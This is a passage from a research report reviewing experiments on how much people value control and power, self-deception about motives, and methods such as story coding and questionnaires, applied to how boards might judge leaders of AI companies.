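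*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) gives a worked example of how to measure the value a person places on control itself. Suppose a principal would put in an effort of 50 herself and would hand over control if the agent put in at least 40. In one version of the game, keeping control then gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points, while giving it up gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. Later the experimenters show her these two gambles, mixed in with others, without telling her where they came from, and ask for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. Suppose she answers 140 for the first gamble and 160 for the second. She had treated the two as equal when the first came with control, so control itself must have been worth 20 points to her.

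On average, the principals valued the gambles from giving up control 16.7% more highly than those from keeping it. The premium for control grew with the points at stake. It was also larger when the principal and agent had similar interests, which is surprising because handing control to someone who wants the same thing should be easy. A leader may therefore refuse to make way for a like-minded successor even without disagreeing with them about policy.

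Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, replicated this result as part of a study with 210 participants and found no significant differences from the original. They also had pairs of people play the principal together. Pairs who worked well together put very little value on control, but pairs who communicated badly and disagreed valued it about twice as much as individuals did and five times as much as the harmonious pairs. The researchers found this pattern only when they explored the data afterwards, and it is unclear whether quarrels make people cling to control or result from it. The difference would matter a good deal to anyone judging a company's founders by how they behaved during a dispute.

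However, a principal who keeps control decides her own earnings as well as the agent's, and she is not subject to the agent's decisions. The principals' premium therefore does not measure the intrinsic power motive, which is about influence over others.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives with 244 students in Cologne. Students bid for the right to pick a card that determined their earnings. If a student's bid failed, another player picked the card to suit himself, and that card determined the student's earnings. In some rounds, the winner's card also affected the other player's earnings. The students bid more than their attitude to risk could explain, by about a fifth of the amount at stake. But they did not bid more in the rounds where winning gave them power over the other player.

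In a third version, the winner had only one card to pick, and it always paid the higher amount. Winning only protected the student from the other player's decision, and gave them no choice or power. Students overbid by just as much. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference. Dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version and the statistical model, while a liking for power best explained those of only 5% to 8%. The 77% comes from the third version, for which they analysed 22 students. In the other versions, a liking for free choice would explain the bids equally well.

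Like Neri and Rommeswinkel, Ferreira and colleagues found that people who value control mostly do not value it for the power it gives them. They ran the original game with human agents in France and Japan and again found a premium for control. The premium remained when they replaced the agent with a computer program, which left the principal with nobody to dominate or be dominated by. In a third version, the program played on behalf of a human who only received the money. This gave the principal power over a person again but did not significantly raise the premium. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people want to carry out their own decisions, a motive they call self-reliance. They found no sign of the dislike of human interference that Neri and Rommeswinkel had found, so the two teams disagree about what people want instead of power.

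These findings are compatible with the Power Game. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players never learned how their choices affected the other person, as they point out, and Ferreira's principals affected the passive human only through a project that might fail. Pikulina and Tergiman's students stopped paying for power when chance came between them and their partner, so we would expect experiments with indirect power to find little demand for it. Averages can also hide a minority who will pay for power. In the online experiment, 41.4% of people did, but the average payment was only 2.5% of what participants had, because most of the others paid nothing and some paid to avoid it. The premium for decision rights was 16.7%. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, but the difference suggests that power over others accounts for only a small part of why an ordinary person likes to be in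 charge.

For a board, this means that refusing to give up control is weak evidence of the intrinsic power motive. A founder who won't let investors overrule him is in much the same position as the students in Cologne, most of whom wanted to be left alone. It would be stronger evidence if he also wanted a say in matters that didn't affect his own work, such as how other teams spend their budgets, because someone who only dislikes interference has no reason to want that.

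### What people do with power once they have it

A board also needs to know whether power will change the person it appoints. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, made participants the leaders of small groups and let them decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could choose options that were good for the group or antisocial ones that raised their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The experimenters varied the leaders' power by changing how many followers and how many options they had. In a first study with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each led to more corrupt choices.

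The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. The experimenters had measured the leaders' testosterone and personality, including honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. Other researchers should replicate this last finding before anyone relies on it.

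If this carries over to companies, a character test at the time of appointment might correctly identify an honest candidate but predict little about how that person will behave after five years in charge. This favors structural safeguards, which do not depend on the leader staying the same.

However, Bendahan's leaders were taking money, so the study shows power weakening people's restraint. Russell claimed something different, that experiencing power makes people love it more. Testing his claim would require measuring what people will pay for power before and after they have had some. Pikulina and Tergiman came close to this by repeating the paying part of their game at the end of the session. Of the students who had paid only for power, 82% did so again. Those students' average maximum price went from $1.24 to $1.17, so their taste for power had not grown, and they had become no meaner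 to their partners. But the session lasted at most an hour, which Pikulina and Tergiman say may have been too short for power to corrupt anyone.

In *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments that put participants in charge of a group. They told some participants that their position was secure and others that it might pass to somebody else. They had also measured how much each participant liked to dominate others. Most leaders acted in the group's interest. The exceptions were leaders who both liked to dominate and had an insecure position. They withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable member from influencing the task.

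Of all the experiments on holding power, this one comes closest to the behaviour a board should fear, because the leaders damaged their group to stay in charge. (They may have wanted the benefits of the position as well as the position itself.) It also suggests looking at what happened to a candidate's most obvious successor when the candidate's own position was shaky. How the candidate treated able subordinates while secure in a job is not very informative, because in the experiments even the dominant leaders behaved well when they were secure.

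Maner and Mead also found that even dominant leaders with insecure positions stopped undermining their group when it was competing against a rival group, perhaps because they needed their best people to win. AI companies have been competing fiercely for years, so their leaders may have had little reason to undermine talented colleagues. If so, their good treatment of those colleagues during the competition is a poor guide to how they would treat them after winning it.

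Many earlier studies of how power affects people did not give participants any actual power. In a typical *power-priming* experiment, participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and the experimenter then looks for changes in how they think or behave. Participants can often guess what the experimenter expects and may act accordingly. Effects that depend on such brief cues have often failed to replicate. The best-known failure involves the "power pose", which is closely related to priming. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes raised testosterone and made people more willing to take risks, based on an experiment with 42 people. When Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015, the posture made participants report feeling more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness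 to take risks. Carney has since said that she no longer believes in the effect.

Studies like these should carry almost no weight in judging executives. The experiments by Bendahan and by Maner and Mead deserve more, though each comes from a single team, because their participants had, or believed they had, real control over other people.

### From volunteers to executives

Experiments that measure how much people will pay for power show that the intrinsic power motive exists and that people differ in it. They do not show how common it is among AI executives. One reason is that the share of people counted as having the motive depends heavily on how much they must be willing to pay to qualify. Among the 178 students in Pikulina and Tergiman's study who chose consistently, 27.5% would pay something for power and nothing for the result. About 14% would pay $1.25 or more, and only 4% would pay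 the full $2. A board presumably would not mind someone who would pay only 25 cents for power, but nobody knows what price in a laboratory corresponds to a dangerous desire for power in office.

The small stakes could mislead in either direction. Gomez-Martinez and Herz think their figures are probably too low, because they measured only power over the earnings of two strangers, and most people would presumably get more satisfaction from broader power. Bartling and colleagues' finding that the premium for control grows with the stakes also suggests the figures are too low, though their larger stakes were only about double the smaller ones. On the other hand, people may spend 14 pence on a whim they would never spend a large sum on. An executive worth a billion dollars would have to give up $82 million to match the 8.2% that the average payer gave up.

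The volunteers signed up for an hour's paid work and a computer offered them a choice about power, whereas executives have competed for authority for decades. Selection on the way to the top could have made the motive more or less common among executives. None of these experimenters followed participants into real jobs, so there is no evidence yet that a person who pays for power in the laboratory will abuse it at work.

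The method works on volunteers partly because they do not know what it is for, so it may not work on a board's candidates for chief executive. Pikulina and Tergiman did not tell students about the fixed packages until they had finished paying for power. Ferreira and colleagues say it is essential that participants do not know that the gambles come from their own earlier choices. A candidate would have advisers, who could read full descriptions of the tests in the published papers.

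A power-motivated candidate who knows what the test measures can pass by declining to pay for power over two strangers. He gives up a pleasure worth about 14 pence and may get control of a company in return. Passing would distinguish other candidates from him only if the sacrifice were too great for him to make, and it is close to nothing. Every informed candidate would decline to pay, and some might even pay to hand the decision to someone else in order to look modest.

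A low-stakes test is easy to fake. Raising the stakes would make faking harder, but the test would no longer isolate the power-seeking motive. If a board asked a candidate to give up authority over something that matters, such as when to release a model, he would have good reasons to want the decision to go one way, and the method works only when he has none.

A board could instead look for the same situation arising naturally in the candidate's past work, before the candidate expected anyone to take notice. Every manager faces choices they admit they do not care about, such as which of two equally good suppliers to use or where a team should sit. Some managers let whoever is nearest decide, and others insist on approving the choice. Former colleagues would probably remember which the candidate did. The evidence would be rough, since a manager may insist out of habit or anxiety, but the candidate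 would have had little reason to pretend at the time.

The price method would be more useful for studying executives as a group. If several hundred managers and researchers at AI companies took the test anonymously, none of them would gain anything by faking it. Researchers could then compare senior people with junior ones, and both with the general public, to find out whether the motive is more common towards the top. They would need to offer larger sums than 14 pence. The results would not identify any individual, but they would give boards an estimate of the motive's base rate, which boards now lack and could use to interpret all their other evidence.

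## Experiments on self-deception about one's own motives

Asking candidates why they want influence is informative only if they know their own reasons and are willing to give them. Psychologists have long doubted that people know their reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. The shoppers had nothing to gain by being wrong about their reasons, whereas a flattering but mistaken account may help a candidate for chief executive win the job.

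### Why people might deceive themselves

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people hide some of their motives from themselves in order to hide them better from others. Von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Conscious lying takes visible mental effort. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists longer pauses, a higher-pitched voice and fewer hand gestures among the signs. Someone who believes the false story shows none of these signs, does not have to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and may be punished less if others discover that the story is false.

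Trivers had already applied this to motives in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*. He thought people could be unaware of what was driving them while also having respectable thoughts they could cite if challenged. When he himself wanted to travel to point C but couldn't justify the expense, he would jump at a reason to visit nearby point B and think of C only when he got there. A founder could similarly gain sole control of a company through several steps that each had a good reason, without ever lying about a plan.

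Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, found the theory convincing where there is an audience to fool, but thought psychologists applied it too freely. He would speak of self-deception only if a person holds an accurate belief as well as the false one, so a thermostat that reads too high is merely inaccurate. Kurzban (2012), in a review of Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, made a similar complaint about Trivers's example of a pilot who underestimated the ice on his wings, because the pilot had nobody to persuade. Kurzban also thought Trivers paid too little attention to the harm done by false beliefs, which can spoil every decision that depends on them.

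Others accept that people deceive themselves but disagree about the purpose. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, ask why everyone isn't a psychopath if smooth lying is so useful. They suggest that people deceive themselves to avoid guilt, so that they can mislead others and still think well of themselves. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may have evolved for its direct benefits to the individual. The blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) discusses Trivers's account alongside that of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think human reasoning is built for finding arguments that will persuade other people, and that we persuade ourselves as a by-product. In *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers responded to commentaries on their theory and concluded that none required a major change to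 it.

Most of this dispute makes little difference to a board, because a candidate who sincerely misreports a motive is equally misleading on every account. Pinker's distinction does matter, because a clever interviewer might uncover a power motive that the candidate still knows about at some level, but can't uncover one the candidate never noticed. In that case the board will have to rely on the candidate's behavior.

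### Betting on one's own performance

The economists van der Weele and Schwardmann recall in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that when von Hippel and Trivers wrote, nobody had tested whether people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017). In their first experiment, 288 people in Munich took a short intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they would meet four "employers" face to face and would earn €15 if a randomly chosen employer rated them among the top two in their group. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

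Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. The experimenters used each answer to choose between giving the participant a bet that she was in the top two and giving her a lottery. If she said 60%, she got the lottery when its chance of winning was above 60%, and the bet when it was below. Overstating her confidence could leave her with the worse gamble, so she did best by reporting what she really believed.

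Since half of the participants were in the top two, the average answer should have been 50%. It was 57.8% among those who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0% among those who did. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was barely statistically significant. A second experiment with 400 people, which brought the total to 688, found a difference of about 5 points after adjusting for test scores.

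The extra confidence helped participants persuade the employers. Before the interviews, the experimenters had shown each participant a ball whose colour correctly indicated whether their rank was good or bad three times out of four. Among people with the same true rank, luck determined who got good or bad news, so the experimenters could isolate the effect of confidence. Each additional point of confidence raised the employers' estimates by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Participants spoke only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two, but confident people were more convincing even when they stated the same number as others.

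Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested why participants inflated their beliefs. Those who thought that confidence wins interviews inflated their beliefs more, which fits Trivers's theory, although this result was statistically marginal. If the purpose were to avoid guilt, participants who were more averse to lying should also have inflated their beliefs more, but they did not. The most assertive participants were confident from the start, and news of the interview changed their beliefs much less than those of unassertive participants. Executives are probably closer to the assertive end. If so, a board could not get a more accurate answer from them by asking without warning.

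It is still unclear whether a trained interviewer would do better. In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute tutorial on detecting lies, but by chance only 2 of the 48 people they interviewed had received false good news, which is too few to show whether the tutorial helped.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, reached similar conclusions with a different design. Their team included von Hippel, so it was not a test by sceptics. Participants took a general-knowledge quiz, and half of them wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well before estimating their own scores. Their estimates were higher than the other participants' by about two-thirds of a correct answer out of 31, a small effect roughly a third the size of Schwardmann and van der Weele's in standardised terms. When participants could choose which of their answers to check,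 those who had to persuade others searched in a way that gave them more favourable information about their performance.

These experiments concern people's beliefs about their ability. People may find it even easier to distort beliefs about their own motives, because no test score can contradict them. But no experimenter has yet paid people to convince others of their good intentions and then measured what they privately believed about their own intentions.

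### Debaters who drew a side at random

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested whether the effect holds outside the laboratory by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union. After 15 minutes to prepare, debaters judged how likely certain relevant facts were to be true and how likely each side was to win in the other rooms, with money at stake for accuracy.

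Debaters who drew opposite sides had held the same beliefs before the motions were announced. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were about 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on who would win, each favouring its own side. An hour of listening to the opposing arguments did not close the gap, and a prize ten times larger did not significantly reduce it. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about the strength of their case.

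The effects in the field study were about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Journals tend to publish striking results, so the laboratory average is probably too high. When other researchers repeated one of the laboratory studies, a simulated lawsuit first run in 1995, they found an effect about half the original size. The field study is better evidence than most of the laboratory work because of its size and because its plan of analysis was published in advance.

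Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. The side they were randomly assigned had almost no effect on the split before the debate and only a small effect afterwards. Some online participants may have rushed this question, but the result suggests that taking a side changes people's stated beliefs more than their donations.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as self-deception. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side, and that part of the shift in their beliefs came from failing to allow for this imbalance. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate this explanation from self-deception. Some people wrote messages to persuade others about a social issue, while others summarised the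 arguments for one side and had nobody to persuade. If the summarisers' beliefs shift as much as the persuaders', a wish to deceive is not needed to explain the effect. Zhang and Rand state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

People come to believe the case they make. The leaders of AI companies have spent years telling investors, recruits and governments that the world will be safer if their company builds advanced AI first. Nobody has measured how years of advocacy affect a person's beliefs. Cowen may well be right that these leaders are sincere, but some of their sincerity could come from making this case as part of their job.

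### Fair procedures and convenient ignorance

C. Daniel Batson's experiments come closer to motives, because they compare what people did with how moral they thought they had been. In Batson and colleagues' *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), participants assigned one task to themselves and another to someone else, who did not in fact exist. One task offered a chance of a reward and the other was dull. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 took the task with the possible reward, although only one of the 20 later said that taking it themselves was the moral choice.

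In the next study, the experimenters gave participants a coin and suggested that flipping it would be fair. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it in private. Nine of those ten then took the better task, which would happen only about 1% of the time with a fair coin. Of the ten who didn't flip, nine also took the better task. Whether someone flipped the coin therefore did not predict which task they took. But in experiments of this kind, people who flipped the coin rated their own conduct as more moral than did those who openly took what they wanted.

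Groups of ten are very small, but the pattern has held up in Batson's later experiments, where 85% to 90% of those who flipped a coin got the better task. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) tested whether people manage to feel moral in this situation by misremembering or misreading what they did, or by not comparing it with their standards. The experiments pointed to the second explanation. When participants sat in front of a mirror, which tends to make people think about their standards, only half of those who flipped took the better task. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, later tested whether people had cheated because fairness wasn't on their minds, and found no support for that. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes a similar experiment by others, in which 85% of 42 people declined to let a computer assign the tasks at random,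 gave themselves the short one, and thought this was fair.

Some researchers interpret the coin flips more charitably. They think people flip honestly hoping that chance will give them what they want without self-reproach, and start making excuses only when it doesn't. On this interpretation, a leader who sets up an independent safety review may sincerely intend at the time to follow its findings. A board should therefore check whether the leader found fault with the reviewers after they recommended delaying a product.

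People can also protect a good opinion of themselves by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked students to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, students still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they could see which option was better for the stranger only if they clicked a button, which they could do for free. About 44% never clicked. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten students chose the equal split.

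This finding has replicated well. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40% chose not to know how their decision would affect someone else. The option to remain ignorant reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. Inattention or laziness probably explains some of this ignorance, but not all of it. Participants who chose to find out were more generous than those who were simply given the information, which suggests that less generous people had avoided it.

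A candidate's questions may therefore be better evidence of their motives than the concerns they state. A chief executive who never asks whether a decision will harm someone can truthfully say afterwards that nobody told them. One who wants to know will ask before deciding, and the request will usually leave a record.

### When the ethical question disappears

In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who studied ethics in organisations, used the title phrase for a related process, in which a person making a decision stops seeing an ethical question in it and sees only a commercial or legal one. One cause they list is euphemism, as when executives describe a plan to strip a board of its votes as simplifying governance. Another is moving in small steps, each so similar to the last that it doesn't seem to need a fresh decision. They add that people misjudge how far they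 are responsible for an outcome and can't see their own conduct from outside.

*Ethical Fading* is a theoretical paper, but the two researchers had published experiments in 1999 that support part of it. Participants played managers who had agreed to limit pollution. Those who faced a small chance of a small fine kept the agreement less often than those who faced no fine. The weak penalty seems to have made managers consider what was worth paying for instead of what was right. A company that attached a token penalty to a safety promise might likewise make the promise less likely to be kept.

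In *The ethical mirage* (2010), Tenbrunsel, Kristina Diekmann, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and Max Bazerman extended the account to cover what happens before, during and after a decision. They distinguish a "should" self, which holds a person's principles, from a "want" self, which holds their desires. People predict their behavior with the should self, because the situation is still remote and abstract, but act with the want self when the moment comes. Afterwards, they remember what they did as consistent with their principles, so they learn little from their wrong prediction.

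The paper is mainly a synthesis, and its three parts do not have equally good support. The gap between prediction and action is well documented:

- Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women how they would react if a male interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. Some 68% said that they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then put 25 women through what they believed was a real job interview containing such questions, and none refused.
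- Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil for charity in a few weeks' time. While 83% predicted that they would, only 43% did. The students expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one, so they judged other people much more accurately than themselves.

There is less evidence on memory, but it is reasonable. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Ryan Carlson and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments in which 3,190 people divided money with a stranger and later recalled how much they had given. Those who had given less than they considered fair tended to remember giving more than they had, even when paid to remember correctly.

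### Fabricated data

Some well-known research on dishonesty has since been discredited. The worst case for this report is a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Bazerman, which reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. It included a field experiment on more than 13,000 car insurance policies, and government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported failing to reproduce the effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people and in a direct replication with 1,235. The next year Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denies fabricating them.

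In 2023 Data Colada alleged that somebody had also tampered with the data from one of the paper's laboratory experiments, which Gino had run, and with data in three of her other papers. Journals retracted those three as well. Harvard investigated, concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. Data Colada did not accuse Bazerman of fabrication.

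The retractions remove the best-known evidence that a small change to a pledge makes people honest, but they do not affect the experiments described above by Schwardmann and van der Weele, Batson, or Dana, Weber and Kuang. The retractions also cast doubt on separate research on "unethical amnesia", the claim that people's memories of their own misdeeds grow unusually vague, because Gino was one of its two main authors. In 2018, another team tried to replicate part of that research using imagined misdeeds and failed. Carlson's study is safer to cite on memory.

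### Interviews, mission statements and oaths

The value of sincerity as evidence depends on how many power-seekers know their own motive. In the invented case used earlier, 20 of every 100 candidates have the intrinsic power motive. Suppose an interviewer could spot every conscious liar, which no real interviewer can. If half of the 20 know their motive and lie about it, the interviewer catches 10, and 10 of the remaining 90 (11%) have the motive. If only 2 of the 20 know and lie, the interviewer catches those 2, and 18 of the remaining 98 (18%) have it, which is barely lower than the original 20%.

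Holding an interview may even lower that number. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that attempts to detect private information could lead people to deceive themselves, and so set off an arms race. If boards asked every candidate about power, candidates would prepare persuasive answers, and the debaters started to believe theirs after only 15 minutes of preparation. Mission statements raise the same problem. A founder who drafts one is writing an argument for an audience, and so will probably believe it more afterwards.

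Private writing should be better evidence of people's motives, and court cases sometimes make it public, as they did with the journal of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. But it can still reflect self-deception, since Trivers thought that people tell themselves a flattering account before anyone asks for one.

Candidates' predictions about their own behavior deserve less weight than their descriptions of present aims. "Would you step down if the board asked you to?" is the sort of question Woodzicka and LaFrance asked 197 women, and candidates will probably answer it just as sincerely and with as little foresight. The error is likely to grow after an incentive shift, because the candidate made the prediction when they had much less to lose by stepping down. A board would do better to ask about a time when the candidate did give something up, and to check the answer with people who were there.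 It might also ask what most people in the post would do, since participants in the daffodil study predicted other people's behavior more realistically than their own.

Oaths have a slightly better record than the retracted paper would suggest. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States, who could cheat on a tax in an online game. Ten of the oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oaths mentioned the specific behaviour in question. But people took these oaths just before a small temptation, whereas a chief executive would have to keep one for years while the temptation grew.

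### Can a flattering belief bind the person who holds it?

A leader who sincerely believes that they want power only to serve humanity may have to act accordingly to keep believing it. If so, a board should care less about whether the belief was originally true. McKay and colleagues describe a mechanism that could cause this. People infer what they are like from their own behaviour, so they may keep doing what a good person would do because stopping would severely damage their self-esteem. People who want to appear good to themselves could then act in some of the same ways as people who are good.

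Indirect evidence supports this. Most of Dana, Weber and Kuang's students gave up a dollar when they could see exactly what keeping it would do to the stranger. Batson's participants behaved more fairly in front of a mirror, and some of the oaths worked. Nobody has tested it on people with real power, or for longer than a short session.

The same experiments show the limits of this constraint. The students kept the extra dollar once they could avoid knowing its effect, and the coin-flippers found a way to disregard the result and still feel fair. A flattering belief seems to restrain people only from acts that they cannot reconcile with it, and they can reconcile a belief such as "I am the one who can be trusted with this" with almost any increase in power.

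This gives a board another reason to avoid the vague promises that Schelling warned about. A leader who has promised to "share control when the time is right" can put off doing so forever with a clear conscience. If the leader instead promises to give up a stated number of votes on a stated date, they will know on that date whether they have kept the promise.

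## Questionnaires, hidden-motive tests and ratings by colleagues

People who misjudge their own motives will misreport them even when they answer honestly. Psychologists have therefore tried to measure motives without asking about them. The best-known method is to have people make up stories.

### Stories about pictures

In the Picture Story Exercise, a participant looks at a picture, such as one of a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and then spends about five minutes writing a story about it. The participant does this for four to six pictures, and trained coders then search the stories for *power imagery*. *A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation* (Schultheiss, 2007) counts characters taking forceful action, giving advice that nobody asked for, trying to control, persuade or impress people, or worrying about reputation. If the captain lectures the passenger about life jackets,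 the writer scores for power. The total score measures the writer's *need for power*.

Researchers based these categories on observed differences between people. In 1957, for example, Joseph Veroff compared stories by students standing for election with stories by other students. Coders must agree with an expert's scoring more than 85% of the time before they start.

People's scores are only fairly stable. Schultheiss cites a correlation of 0.61 between tests a week apart and 0.55 between tests eight months apart, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.55, nearly a third of the people who scored in the top half the first time would score in the bottom half the second time. That is stable enough for comparing groups, but not for a board judging one person.

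Schultheiss describes the need for power as a lasting preference for having an impact on others, which some people enjoy much more than others do. This is close to the intrinsic power motive, because the pleasure comes from the influence itself.

The psychologist David McClelland and the consultant David Burnham thought managers needed to want power. For *Power Is the Great Motivator* (1976), they tested more than 50 managers in one large American company and asked their subordinates about morale. More than 70% of the managers had a higher need for power than the average person. Among sales managers, 80% of those with high-morale teams wanted power more than they wanted to be liked, compared with 10% of those with low-morale teams.

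McClelland and Burnham also distinguished two kinds of power motive according to how much restraint, or "inhibition", a person's stories contained. Researchers usually measure inhibition by counting how often the word "not" appears. People with a high need for power and little restraint were more likely to be rude, drink too much and collect status symbols such as fancy cars. Those with more restraint wrote about characters who used power on someone else's behalf. As managers, they ran clearer organisations, and their staff were loyal to the institution rather than to them.

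Both kinds of manager wanted power, but the restrained ones had more self-control. A board that appointed only the restrained kind could therefore still choose a patient power-seeker, who would probably score high on both power and restraint. McClelland and Burnham also report that restrained managers believed strongly in centralised authority, which would be a concern in someone who may control superintelligence. One sales manager, whom they call George Prentice, had exactly the profile they recommend, yet his colleagues thought he would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead.

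Burnham ran a firm that sold consulting based on this kind of research, so independent tests matter. Cornelius and Lane tested the recommended profile on 21 managers and 18 curriculum directors at a chain of language schools and found little support for it (*The power motive and managerial success in a professionally oriented service industry*). Their sample, like the original one, was small.

Need for power as measured by stories does not correlate with questionnaire measures of the same motive, according to *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*. Supporters of the story method think this is because the stories reveal a motive that people can't report. If so, that motive and the one people do report influence different kinds of behaviour. Schultheiss describes an experiment in which story scores predicted people's gestures and fluency when they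 tried to persuade someone, but not the arguments they chose. Boards mostly worry about deliberate choices, such as whether a leader will give up votes, and story scores may not predict those well.

### Scoring speeches, by hand and by machine

Executives are unlikely to write stories for a researcher, but they do give speeches. David Winter, who developed the standard scoring system for power, adapted it to any text and applied it to the first inaugural address of every American president. In Winter (2011), *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician*, the number of power images per thousand words correlates at 0.41 with historians' ratings of a president's greatness and at 0.55 with entering a war, so a high score could be read as a good or a bad sign. Little can be inferred from the score about how badly a person wants to keep the job. Time reported that Franklin Roosevelt, the only president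 to win four elections, was not remarkably high in need for power when Winter and a colleague first scored him.

Whether Barack Obama's scores look high depends on the comparison group. His inaugural address had 13.8 power images per thousand words, about two standard deviations above the average for modern presidents. The speech in which he announced his candidacy had 11.2, slightly below average for the candidates that year. Winter offers several explanations, including that Obama's advisers toned down the language of power until he had won. A speechwriter drafted the inaugural address, but Winter points out that Obama chose the speechwriter and revised the drafts. John McCain's score was high in 2008 largely because he kept using the word "fight".

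The situation also affects how much power imagery people use. *War Motives*, a set of slides on messages between governments, compares the balance between power imagery and affiliation imagery early and late in two crises. The balance moved towards power in July 1914 and sharply towards affiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. Mostly the same people were in charge throughout each crisis, so the change probably reflects events more than character. An AI executive's speeches during a price war or a safety scandal would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

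Coding implicit motives by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes per person, and researchers have recently trained language models to do it. Nilsson and colleagues trained theirs on 85,028 sentences for *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025). The models' agreement with human coders on the need for power was 0.87. Agreement between single human coders averaged 0.75 in four earlier studies listed in the *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*.

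Other comparisons are less favourable to automated scoring. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, 2026) tested three such models on 1,358 sentences from Winter's training manual. Their correlations with the expert's scores for power were 0.61, 0.65 and 0.78, and the highest came from a model Ring had helped to build. In one sentence, the narrator recalls a woman pushing them through the ice on a skating trip, a memory that now makes people laugh. The manual scores the sentence for both power and affiliation. One model scored it for both, one for power only and one for neither.

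All three models do worse on political speeches than on picture stories. Ring (2026) adds in *Motivational Computing* that his team's model handles idiom and metaphor poorly, and recommends that people keep checking the results. Anyone can now score all of AI executives' public statements in an afternoon, but the scores would still depend on the speechwriter and the occasion. Candidates could also prepare for the picture test by practising with the free models until their stories scored low.

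### What the questionnaires ask

Questionnaires are cheaper, and each of the common ones measures something adjacent to the intrinsic power motive.

Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues published the social dominance orientation scale in 1994. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with statements, for example that it is probably good for certain groups to be at the top and others at the bottom. Their answers are only weakly related to how much they like to dominate the people around them, so someone who favors equality between groups but wants to run everything would get a low score.

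Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow's motivation-to-lead scale (2001) comes closer to measuring power-seeking. It distinguishes people who enjoy leading, people who feel a duty to lead, and people who don't weigh up what they will get out of leading. One item for the first group is a statement that the respondent usually prefers leading a group to following. Someone who agrees may love power, or may just be good at organising people and hate unfocused meetings.

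Scales for dark traits rely on direct questions about unattractive conduct. On the "Dirty Dozen", a 12-item scale that Peter Jonason and Gregory Webster published in 2010, people report whether they tend to manipulate others to get their way, lack remorse, or want others to admire them. Only the last is clearly about what a person wants, and Russell would have called that desire vanity.

### Who becomes a leader and who leads well

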